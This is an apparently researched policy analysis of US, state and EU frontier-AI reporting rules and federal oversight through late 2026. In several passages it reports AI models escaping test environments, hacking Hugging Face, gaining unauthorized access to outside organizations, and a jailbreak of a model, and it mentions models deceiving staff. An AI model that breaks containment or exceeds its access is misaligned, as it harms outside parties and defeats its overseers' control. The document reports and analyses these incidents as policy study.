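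Companies can show that they comply by following a code of practice that the Commission published in July 2025. Those that sign the code's safety chapter send a safety framework and a report on each model to the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these rules. They also promise to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving a model within five days. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined, but companies that do not sign must still meet the Act's requirements.

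| | Section 4.2 and the 2024 survey | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | Order revoked in January 2025 | In force | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | In force; enforceable since August 2026 |
| Trigger | Training or planning a model above 10^26 operations, or having a large cluster; in practice, receiving the survey | Training a model above 10^26 operations; most duties also require revenue above $500 million | Nearly the same as California | Model above 10^25 operations, offered in the EU |
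| Content | Training plans, protection of weights, red-team results, clusters | Safety framework, model reports, internal-use risks, incidents | Similar to California | Notice of the model, evaluations, risk reduction, cybersecurity, incidents |
| Recipient | BIS | The public and the Office of Emergency Services | The public and the Department of Financial Services | AI Office |
| Publicity | Confidential | Frameworks and model reports public; the rest confidential | Similar to California | Mostly confidential |
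| Whistleblowers | No protection | Protection for some employees | Apparently only general state labor law | EU whistleblower law |
| Maximum penalty | $10,000 and a year in prison | $1 million per violation | $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations | 3% of worldwide annual sales or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Power over release | None | None | None over individual models | Commission can restrict or withdraw a model |

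A company with $20 billion in annual sales could face an EU fine of up to $600 million. California's maximum of $1 million per violation is small for any company the law counts as large, so damage to the company's reputation would probably matter more than the fine.

### Federal attempts to override the state laws

On 11 December 2025, Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that stand in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard". Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days later. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) treats the timing as a sign of growing conflict between the states and Washington.

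An executive order cannot repeal a state law. Blocking one would take an act of Congress, a valid federal regulation or a court ruling, and none appears to have blocked SB 53 or the RAISE Act by early December 2026. Illinois has since enacted a frontier AI law too, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

New York's new AI office can also accept federal laws or guidance as an alternative standard for incident reports, according to the law firm Davis Polk. If the federal government introduced a suitable reporting duty, developers might not have to report the same incident under two sets of rules.

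### What California's law has produced

SB 53's most visible results are the published frameworks and model reports. It is unclear how much of this material exists because of the law, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were already publishing long accounts of their safety tests in 2024, when nothing required them to. SB 53 clearly did make large developers liable to fines for ignoring their own frameworks or making materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. California's attorney general does not appear to have fined anyone so far.

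The state has not published any incident reports, which are exempt from its public records law. Its first annual summary of the reports, which will omit company names, is due in January 2027.

The first well-known test of the incident rules came in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a testing environment and hacked Hugging Face. California said the breach did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, blamed Governor Newsom for vetoing his stronger bill, SB 1047, in 2024. In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had once opposed (Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The hack, rather than the law, seems to have caused this change in position.

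Section 4.2 would probably not have done better, because it did not require incident reporting. Under the proposed quarterly rule, BIS could have used its open-ended questions to ask about escapes from test environments. Depending on when it asked, it might have received an answer in August or as late as November, whereas OpenAI announced the breach in July.

In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) argue that California still needs to ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. They see the law mainly as a way to produce evidence for later policies. One year is too short to judge it by that standard, especially since the state is still working out how detailed frameworks should be and how to sort incident reports.

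### Anthropic's August report

A reporting law's usefulness depends on what companies write in their reports. In August 2026, Anthropic published its second *Risk Report*, a 186-page assessment of the dangers from its models. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that it revealed a lot of information that the company did not have to disclose (Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*). For example, Anthropic admitted that its classifiers, the automated filters meant to catch dangerous uses, had an eleven-month gap that it had not noticed earlier (ai.rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026).

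In the report, Anthropic was less frank about how much AI was speeding up its own research. This matters for safety because a company whose models help build their successors may soon have much more dangerous models, with less time to test them. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR, a nonprofit evaluator, was allowed to read the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below two, and that the company added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Using figures in the private version, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

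The difference between 1.97 and 2 is trivial, and Anthropic's public sentence matched its best estimate. But the company left out its doubts, all of which a reader would have wanted to know about. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

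SB 53's ban on misleading statements would probably not have helped, because Anthropic could point to a central estimate below two and to internal evidence that this estimate was more likely too high than too low. Its statement could therefore be defensible in court even if it gave the public too reassuring a picture.

METR (2026) had also criticized the previous report, the February edition, concluding that the evidence did not adequately support Anthropic's claim that the risk from automated research was very low. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still accepted the conclusion because of other evidence that had appeared since. Both times, an outside reviewer agreed with the overall verdict on risk but found fault with the case for it.

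METR also carried out a much larger investigation from August to October 2026. Its staff held about fifteen interviews at Anthropic and studied internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or three times as fast would not have surprised them. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR's staff found most informative, on the grounds that the details could help other developers move faster.

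That is a fairly persuasive reason not to publish, but it does not apply to a confidential report to the government, such as an answer to a BIS survey. Training data and forecasts of this kind were close to what section 4.2 covered. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) suggests that Congress subpoena the full evidence from Anthropic. A subpoena would be less necessary if an agency were already collecting that evidence.

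However, skilled evaluators needed eleven weeks inside the company to reach an uncertain estimate. BIS officials reading a questionnaire might well have accepted "not yet by a factor of 2" and asked nothing further. METR's work also depended on Anthropic's consent. An earlier METR review of another part of the August report, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), disclosed that METR saw only the report itself and that Anthropic could have vetoed publication. Anthropic made no redactions, but a less cooperative company could decline to be examined.

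### The European inquiries

The European Commission has begun to compel AI companies to provide information. Besides the Hugging Face breach, it is looking into tests in which Anthropic's Claude reached the internet and gained unauthorized access to three outside organizations. Both companies first gave the AI Office documents voluntarily. The office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to a Euronews report summarized by Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said in October that such requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world. The requests covered outside evaluation, monitoring of how people use models, and security, including whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

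*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report from 4 December that the European Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

This is the best available evidence that compulsory questions can add something to voluntary disclosure, since officials who had both options found the voluntary documents inadequate. How much they add is not yet known because the replies are confidential. The process has also been slow for an early-warning system. The Commission sent its requests about three months after OpenAI disclosed its breach and had announced no finding by early December.

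The inquiries may also fail on legal grounds. The AI Act exempts research, and both incidents happened during testing. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research, but some lawyers doubt that the Act covers this. Section 4.2 was clearer because its duties began with training. The Commission, however, can fine a company and restrict its models.

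### How much of the federal duty these laws replaced

Any comparison favors the laws that make more information public, because outsiders would not know if companies told BIS anything in 2024 that was more useful than what is in their public frameworks. Circumstances also changed between 2024 and 2026. In 2024, probably only two American companies were training models above 10^26 operations, and no known model had escaped a test and hacked another company. By 2026, developers were under much more public pressure to disclose, whatever the law required. The EU's experience is an especially rough guide to what BIS could have achieved, because companies that want to sell in Europe have a strong reason to answer the Commission's questions.

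With those limits, the new laws seem to replace the safety-test reports fairly well. California requires large developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments, and the EU, unlike Biden's order, requires them to carry out evaluations. The laws also add incident reports, fines for misleading the public and protection for some whistleblowers, which section 4.2 lacked.

The clearest loss is information about companies' training plans. Under SB 53, a company does not have to tell anyone when it will start its next large run. The EU's two-week notice comes closest to replacing that information, since a company often knows before a run ends that it will exceed 10^25 operations. But the notice goes to the European Commission and gives much less warning than the six months planned in the unfinished BIS rule. None of the three laws requires the owner of a large computing cluster to report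 it.

State and European laws only partly replace the reports on weight security. California's frameworks must describe how developers protect unreleased weights, according to Brookings, but a company could have given BIS more detail in confidence. The EU can demand similar information, but an American agency would be better placed to warn a company about a specific foreign hacking operation.

Neither California nor the EU has routine access to classified American knowledge about weapons. If a company's tests suggested that a model could help someone design a nuclear device, Energy Department experts could judge whether the model's answers were correct. California may share incident reports with the federal government (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025), but only after an incident has occurred. The advantage of reporting to the federal government was partly theoretical, because BIS had no good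 system for passing reports to other agencies. Federal experts can still test models when developers agree.

The remaining gap is largest for a model that a company trains for its own use and never offers in Europe. California should receive a summary of any assessment the company makes of the risks of using the model. But no current law requires the company to tell the federal government that it plans to train the model, how it will protect the weights, or what its tests have found.

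## Federal access to frontier models after the revocation

Federal staff continued to test the leading American models under voluntary agreements after January 2025, and by mid-2026 the Trump administration had more influence over model releases than the order's section 4.2 had given the Biden administration. But developers no longer had a general duty to tell the government what they were training, and the later arrangements depend mostly on companies' consent.

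### From AISI to CAISI

In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned AISI into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He dropped "safety" from the name and told the center to focus on risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. CAISI also became the industry's main government contact for voluntary testing.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic did not provide for public transparency about the tests and left out some frontier companies. The Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* reports that Google, Microsoft and several others did not agree to give the government access for national security purposes until May 2026. The publicly known agreements therefore seem not to have covered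 several leading developers for more than a year after the revocation.

CAISI's best-known evaluation of 2025 was of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. In September, CAISI reported that these models trailed American ones and were much easier for attackers to hijack. Anyone could download the models, so CAISI did not need DeepSeek's permission to test them, and the evaluation is little evidence of how much access officials had to unreleased American models.

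The work with American companies was less visible but had practical results. OpenAI said the same month that CAISI had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user, and that OpenAI had fixed them. OpenAI had not known about the flaws, so a questionnaire would probably not have revealed them.

### Executive Order 14409

The administration's next major step was Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026, more than 16 months after revoking Biden's order. It followed Anthropic's announcement in April that its new model, Mythos, was exceptionally good at hacking. Trump had pulled an earlier draft on 21 May, reportedly because he worried that it would hold American companies back in competition with Chinese ones, according to Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026).

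The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA 60 days to develop classified tests of AI models' "advanced cyber capabilities". The NSA's director, after consulting other officials, decides whether a model has reached the threshold on these tests that makes it a "covered frontier model".

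This category depends on what a model can do, whereas Biden's interim threshold depended on how much computation was used to train it. That is a better way to identify models that are good at hacking, because the compute threshold probably missed capable models such as OpenAI's o1. But the tests cover only cyber capabilities, so a model that was mediocre at hacking would apparently not qualify even if it could help someone make a pathogen.

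The same agencies had to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under it, a company can:

- ask the government whether a model still in development counts as a covered frontier model;
- give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners";
- work with officials to choose those partners, who might include operators of critical infrastructure.

The earlier draft would reportedly have asked for up to 90 days. Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* points out that the public may have to wait longer than 30 days, because that period ends when the trusted partners get the model. Even so, the government might first see a model only when it is nearly finished. Under BIS's proposed quarterly reporting rule, officials would have learned about a planned training run up to six months in advance, though they would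 not have been able to try the model.

Section 3(c) of Trump's order states that nothing in the section authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. According to Just Security, Trump could lawfully have created such a requirement only by invoking an existing statute, which the order does not do, or by getting a new law from Congress.

The order does not specify what happens to a company that declines to take part. Breaking Defense (2026) wrote that there is "no opting-out" of the NSA's oversight, because the agency must develop its tests whatever companies do. This is true of models that anyone can use, but to test an unreleased model on a company's own servers, the NSA would normally need the company's help. The Congressional Research Service warned that the system could have gaps if major developers refused to join, the criteria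 were too narrow or the review was too short.

Classification makes the system harder to check. A developer could compare its training compute with Biden's published threshold to know whether it had to report, but it cannot do this with a secret test. Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026) contrasts the classified process with the EU's public criteria. Ropes & Gray (2026), another law firm, noted that an intelligence agency makes the final decision, not a civilian body like NIST. A detailed public test of hacking ability could help attackers, which is a decent argument for keeping the test secret, but it does not require keeping the procedure secret as well.

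Three days after the order, Trump signed a memorandum on the use of AI for national security. It directed the FBI and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence to build "deep, proactive" relationships with frontier AI companies, according to *Trump memo pushes national-security agencies to move faster on AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June, before the voluntary framework was due on 1 August, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an export control directive suspending all access by foreign nationals to two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The ban applied both inside and outside the United States and covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026). Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos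 sends mixed signals* (2026) adds that the directive also cut off cyber defenders from partner countries.

The directive restricted only foreigners' use of the models. But export law can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export, and AI companies do not ordinarily check their users' citizenship. Anthropic said it had to disable both models for every customer, including Americans, to be sure of complying.

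David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, said that a jailbreak of Fable had made a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had "prioritized the continued offering of the consumer model over safety". In Lawfare's summary of this account, the export controls were a reluctant last resort. Anthropic, by contrast, said that a tester had found a narrow jailbreak that revealed a handful of minor vulnerabilities. The government had known about them before Fable's release, and other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them too.

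Outsiders could not easily judge how serious the jailbreak was. Lawfare also reported that the government had no plans for similar controls on other models with comparable hacking abilities. If that is right, Sacks's explanation is incomplete, because an attacker could have switched to one of those models. Some observers suspected retaliation because Anthropic was already in a dispute with the Pentagon, which had threatened in February to use the Defense Production Act against it.

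On 26 June, the government let Anthropic release Mythos 5 again to a restricted group. OpenAI announced its GPT-5.6 models the same day, but limited access to a few partners whose names it had shared with the government. It had shown officials its plans and the models' capabilities beforehand. "At their request, we are starting with a limited preview", the company wrote. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said OpenAI had planned an open launch. OpenAI also said it did not want such a process to become "the long-term default", according to RANE (2026), a risk analysis firm.

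Commerce lifted the controls on both Anthropic models on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring access on 1 July. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch. But the White House said that week that it had neither approved nor disapproved OpenAI's decision, according to Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* (2026).

### Licensing in practice

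Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, called the result a "de facto AI model licensing system" in *The Many Open Questions*, an October 2026 article in Lawfare. He had made the argument at greater length in the think tank's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

Conner accepts that none of the administration's steps amounts to licensing on its own. The administration decides which models to cover, asks for early access to them and helps choose their first users. In June, it showed that it could also remove a model from the market. Two weeks later, OpenAI complied with a request to limit a release. Conner thinks that OpenAI had certainly noticed what happened to Anthropic, and that a program is voluntary "in name only" if companies expect punishment for refusing.

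Commentators with different politics concluded that federal approval had become mandatory in practice. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, described the order as a "de facto involuntary" approval regime. Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, read the GPT-5.6 case as evidence that the whole industry faced a new policy, rather than Anthropic alone receiving special treatment.

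The administration says companies cooperate voluntarily. White House spokeswoman Liz Huston called the order a "common-sense approach of collaborating with industry", in a statement quoted by IAPP. The administration also had not used the Defense Production Act, and OpenAI was under no published legal order.

The administration is right about the legal form, but Conner's description fits what happened in June and July better. OpenAI wanted to release a model to everyone, officials asked it not to, and it waited until they were satisfied. It is less clear that this became a regular system. The evidence is mainly two cases within a month. The administration reportedly finished a framework in early August that would show how officials handle later models, but it declined to publish it. In October, Conner still could not say which models the framework covered, who had access to it, or whether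 it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

The Center for American Progress argues that a president may need to restrict a dangerous model temporarily, and that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. It wants Congress to define that power and add mandatory disclosure and court review. It warns that without these limits, an administration could secretly favor a company in which the president's family had invested, or give one political party early access to a powerful model before an election.

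The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* also calls for legislation, because the government can now suspend a company's main product "under criteria the public has never seen". PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) reports that some people in the industry had begun to wish for Biden-style regulation.

### The weaknesses in cryptography

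On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The researchers made the discoveries in the preceding months while testing unreleased models. The companies said they had promptly told the US government and then consulted it closely on what to disclose and when.

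The government acted on the information before the public knew where it came from. On 2 December, the NSA called for a faster move to post-quantum cryptography, a newer set of encryption standards that are designed to resist quantum computers and are not affected by the weaknesses. Anthropic and OpenAI moved up their own migrations, which had been several years away, to the first half of 2027.

The public part went less smoothly. The NSA urged an immediate speed-up on the same day that it and two other government offices said there was no "immediate and widespread threat". According to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026), Bitcoin fell sharply, and even security experts struggled to tell how serious the problem was. The statements of 5 December were partly meant to calm people.

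This is the best evidence that the government can get an important early warning without a reporting duty. The companies found a danger in models they had not released and told officials, which gave defenders time to replace vulnerable systems. The proposed quarterly reporting rule, which had no provision for urgent reports, might have been slower. Biden's interim list of tests might not have covered the discovery, because the list was about software vulnerabilities and these weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics.

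Still, the case is mainly evidence about two companies that had worked with government testers since 2024. They had strong reasons to cooperate, because their systems relied on encryption that needed replacing and because a leak would have been dangerous for everyone. A company has weaker reasons to report that its security is poor or that its model has deceived its staff. Outsiders also cannot check how promptly the two companies told the government, because the companies are withholding the exact dates of the discoveries.

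On 29 September, Trump signed the White House Accord, a short agreement with leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the four layers of oversight it calls for: internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor and an independent committee of each company's board. The auditors report to the board committee, and none of the layers includes a report to the government. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it created no legal duty. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, said it was "critical" that the companies act responsibly, as they had committed to do in the accord. Clayton also chairs the administration's Super Intelligence Force, an AI task force that Trump announced in October.

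### Whether the government lost sight of development

There is a strong case that the government lost little from the revocation with respect to OpenAI and Anthropic. Government staff could still test their models directly, and by the summer of 2026 officials could also get a company to delay a release. If company reports are meant to let someone act on them, the later arrangements look more useful than a confidential questionnaire at BIS.

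The 2026 arrangements give the government considerable power over releases, but no general right to the information officials need to decide when to stop one. The 2023 order had given it a right to information but no power over release. A company that wants to avoid a repeat of the Fable episode might share more with officials, or it might share less, because a frank report of a dangerous ability could lead them to block a launch.

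It is also unclear whether every leading American developer has joined the testing program. In August 2026, the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models but did not say which companies were taking part (DiMolfetta 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*).

The escapes from test environments in 2026 suggest that companies' voluntary reports leave things out. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a September New York Times report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. It is not publicly known whether OpenAI passed those warnings to the government. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, the institute behind the 2024 memo on existing authorities, said that voluntary reports had "proven insufficient" and called for mandatory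 incident reports, with power to investigate. This supports some kind of reporting duty, though the order's section 4.2 did not cover incidents or staff warnings.

### What section 4.2 could have revealed earlier

The government would have learned almost nothing new from keeping the reporting duty as it stood in January 2025 unless BIS had sent another survey or finished the quarterly rule. If BIS had finished the rule soon after the inauguration, five reporting dates, from 15 April 2025 to 15 April 2026, would have passed before Trump signed Executive Order 14409.

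| Information | Under section 4.2 and the quarterly rule | Under the federal arrangements of late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Large training runs | Required notice of plans for the next six months | No known duty |
| Hacking ability | The company's own test results | Classified government tests, with voluntary access before release |
| Biological risks | The company's own test results | Voluntary testing |
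| Security of model weights | Required answers | No known duty |
| Large computing clusters | Required notice | No known duty |

The clearest loss was of information about developers that had no testing agreement. xAI does not appear to have had one in July 2025, when it released Grok 4, which was almost certainly a reportable model. Under the rule, xAI would have had to notify BIS each quarter of any reportable training run that was planned or under way, and BIS could then have sent questions. Without the rule, xAI could choose whether to tell the government anything.

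For Mythos, the rule might have given officials a few months' warning. If Anthropic had started a reportable training run in November 2025, it would have had to notify BIS by 15 October, about six months before it announced the model. That notice could not have covered Mythos's hacking ability, because training would not have begun. After the January notice, BIS could have asked for any early test results and might have had them by late February. Anthropic may have told CAISI at least as much by then under their agreement, so the rule might have added little in this case.

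Training plans would have been useful even without test results. If NSA staff had known in autumn 2025 that several companies were planning much larger training runs, they could have started building their hacking tests then. Instead, Trump asked for those tests two months after Anthropic announced Mythos, and Commerce pulled two models from the market before the tests were due.

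## What a continued Biden-era course would have added

This section assumes that Kamala Harris won the 2024 election and kept the 2023 order. The companies, courts and technology are unchanged, so xAI still releases Grok 3 in February 2025 and Anthropic still announces Mythos in April 2026. Republicans actually won both houses of Congress, and Harris would probably have faced a Republican or divided Congress if she had won narrowly.

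Nobody can know what a continuation of Biden's AI policy would have added, but his officials left fairly detailed plans. In their last three months, they issued a national security memorandum on AI, an export rule that covered model weights, and an order on data centers. They also left the reporting rule and the cloud customer rules unfinished. These documents are better evidence of what would have followed than campaign speeches, because they assigned specific work to named agencies, much of it due in 2025.

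### What Harris promised

As vice president, Harris took AI risks more seriously than most politicians. In a November 2023 speech, she warned that AI might "endanger the very existence of humanity" and said companies' voluntary commitments were not enough, according to Transformer's *What Kamala Harris means for AI regulation*. She wanted legislation to strengthen AI safety without stifling innovation.

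Harris's campaign promised much less. The main AI passage in its policy book (Harris campaign, 2024) is two sentences long and appears in a chapter on manufacturing. Harris promised to expand the National AI Research Resource and make it permanent, and to "continue the commitments" of the 2023 order on innovation, competitiveness, workers, consumers and the federal AI workforce. The passage does not mention safety tests, reports from developers or licensing. Elsewhere in the book, she offered tax credits for new AI data centers and faster permits for construction.

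The Democratic platform of August 2024 was not much more specific. The Center for AI Policy's *Democratic Platform Nails AI Strategy But Flubs AI Tactics* (2024) praised the platform's language on AI safety but, as the title suggests, not its practical proposals.

The law firm Mintz warned in *A Preview of AI Priorities Under the Next Presidential Administration* (2024) that presidents often do not govern as their campaign statements suggest, so Harris might have done more than she promised, especially if a frightening new model had appeared. But Chatham House's *Harris and Trump's shared goal masks a fundamental AI policy divide* (2024), published the day before the election, predicted mostly continuity, with Congress probably deadlocked, the Commerce Department still in charge, and industry keeping its strong influence. The most reasonable starting assumption is that Harris would have tried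 to finish what Biden had begun.

### Government testing under the October 2024 memorandum

The White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which Biden signed on 24 October, made AISI the government's main contact with developers for voluntary tests before and after release. AISI had to build a lasting ability to test whether unreleased models could help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons, and whether they could be dangerous when acting on their own. The Energy Department was responsible for nuclear risks.

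The memorandum also dealt with a weakness of the 2024 survey, which had no clear route from a worrying answer to someone who could act on it. Any agency that tested an AI system had to share the results with AISI within 30 days. If an agency found that a model could significantly harm public safety, AISI was to tell the developer and pass on any recommended fixes. Most of the deadlines fell after the inauguration:

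- By 21 February 2025, the NSA had to be able to run rapid classified tests of how much a model could help with cyberattacks. The Energy Department was to seek a similar ability for nuclear and radiological risks.
- By 22 April, AISI had to pursue tests of at least two frontier models before their release, if companies cooperated. It also had to tell developers how to measure dangerous abilities and check their safeguards.
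- By 22 May, several agencies had to plan classified tests for chemical and biological threats.
- By 21 July, AISI and the Energy Department each had to send the president the first of their annual reports on what the tests had found.

The target of testing two models was modest, since AISI had already tested one when Biden signed the memorandum and tested o1 soon afterward. The annual reports and classified tests were more ambitious. But all testing of companies' models was voluntary. A developer could refuse to take part, or release a model without making the changes AISI recommended.

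Trump did not revoke the memorandum along with the 2023 order. The Council on Foreign Relations thought he might keep much of it, because Biden had designed it partly to promote American leadership in AI. The NSA may therefore have built its tests on schedule without telling the public. But Trump asked for classified hacking tests in a June 2026 order, which suggests whatever the NSA had by then was not enough. If a Harris administration had met Biden's deadline, it would have had such tests about 17 months before Trump's were due.

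### Export controls on model weights

On 13 January 2025, BIS announced the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which was mostly about chips. BIS gave companies in the United States and 18 allied countries and territories almost unrestricted access to advanced chips, and kept its existing restrictions on China, Russia and other countries under a US arms embargo. Each remaining country faced a limit, which Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025) gives as 790 million units of total processing performance from 2025 to 2027. An H100 counts as about 15,800 units, so the limit was roughly 50,000 H100s, half the number in a cluster at Biden's reporting threshold. Small orders did not count toward the limit, and data center operators that BIS had approved could obtain more.

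The Framework also contained the first US export controls on AI models, according to the National Law Review's *The Parting Blow* (2025). The controls covered the private weights of closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations. A company needed permission to send these weights to most countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025) lists a large exception for companies headquartered in the United States or certain allied countries. These companies could use their models almost anywhere outside the embargoed countries if they stored the weights securely.

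For example, xAI could have stored Grok 3's weights in a data center in India without a license if the site met BIS's security standards. xAI would have needed a license to give an Indian company its own copy, and BIS would normally have refused one.

These rules could have made it harder to steal weights from foreign data centers, but they gave BIS little control over releases. The Framework restricted the movement of weights, so a developer could keep them in the United States and sell access to the model over the internet. It did not restrict weights published for anyone to download, although such releases are the hardest to undo. A closed model was also exempt if a more powerful open model existed, so the controls would have covered fewer models as open ones improved.

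The Framework might have done more to limit foreign developers' access to computing power. Gibson Dunn explains that companies could use some of the Framework's license exceptions only if they did not rent AI computing to users from embargoed countries, including China. Under Trump, BIS did not restrict exports to overseas data centers with large Chinese customers until November 2026, about 18 months after companies would have had to comply with the Framework.

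In practice, no company ever had to comply with the controls on weights. BIS had given companies 120 days, until 15 May 2025, to comply with most of the rule, and a year to meet some of the security standards. On 13 May, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the Framework. BIS's new head, Jeffrey Kessler, told officials not to enforce it, and the department promised a formal notice and a replacement, according to Kirkland & Ellis' *BIS Rescission of the Biden Administration’s AI Diffusion Framework* (2025).

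Gibson Dunn had expected Trump to keep enough of the Framework that companies should prepare for it. That prediction was reasonable in January 2025, since both parties wanted to keep advanced AI from China, but it was wrong, which shows how uncertain such forecasts are.

A Harris administration would probably have kept the Framework but loosened some of its chip limits on close partners such as Israel and Singapore. BIS had already shown that it would overrule the industry when it issued the Framework despite warnings from many American technology companies.

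### Security conditions on federal land

Biden's most binding safety conditions were in an order he signed six days before leaving office. In the White House's *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2025), he told the Defense and Energy Departments to each look for at least three federal sites where companies could build frontier AI data centers. Applicants would have to describe the training they planned to do there and how they would protect it.

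The leases would then require companies to:

- follow federal standards for cyber, supply-chain and physical security, including the protection of model weights;
- sign an agreement with AISI to help it evaluate the models they developed, ran or stored at the site;
- report who was financing the data center and the models that ran in it;
- work with the government on regular assessments of what those models meant for national security.

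The two departments had to include these terms only as far as their legal powers allowed. Still, the terms went further than section 4.2 of the 2023 order, under which a company could report that it had run no tests. A company with a lease would have had to cooperate with AISI's evaluations. Because it had chosen to rent the land, it would also have had more trouble challenging the terms in court than a company challenging a BIS survey.

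The order's reach was much smaller. A developer could avoid the conditions by building on private land, as xAI did in Tennessee and Amazon did for Anthropic in Indiana. Federal sites also came with clean energy and labor conditions that might have deterred some companies. If everything had gone to plan, construction would have started by January 2026 and the data centers would have reached full capacity by the end of 2027. At most, a few sites would have been partly running by late 2026. The plans companies submitted with their applications, due in spring 2025, might have been more useful to the government by then.

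Trump kept this order for six months and revoked it on 23 July 2025, according to the U.S. Code's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*.

### Whether Commerce would have finished its rules

BIS could issue rules quickly when it wanted to. On 26 September 2024, it proposed banning certain Chinese and Russian hardware and software from internet-connected cars. *Securing the Information and Communications Technology and Services Supply Chain* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025), the final rule, was published 112 days later, on 16 January 2025. BIS had proposed the AI reporting rule 15 days before the car rule, which gave it 131 days to finish the AI rule before the inauguration. The two rules have consecutive identification numbers.

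| Rule | Proposed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Connected vehicles | 26 September 2024 | Final after 112 days |
| AI reporting | 11 September 2024 | Unfinished after 131 days |
| Cloud customers | January 2024 | Unfinished after about a year |
| AI Diffusion Framework | Never proposed | Issued directly as an interim final rule in January 2025 |
| Trump's replacement for the Framework | Planned for August 2025 | Missed that date; Commerce withdrew a draft in March 2026 |

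The car rule was also much more complicated than the AI reporting rule. It banned imports and sales, required annual declarations from companies, and set up systems for exemptions and appeals. This makes it unlikely that BIS left the AI rule unfinished because it was too hard to write.

BIS had other reasons to finish the car rule first. It had asked for public comments in March 2024 and received 57 submissions, so it had settled many questions before proposing the rule. The rule also targeted China and Russia, and officials could expect Trump to keep it.

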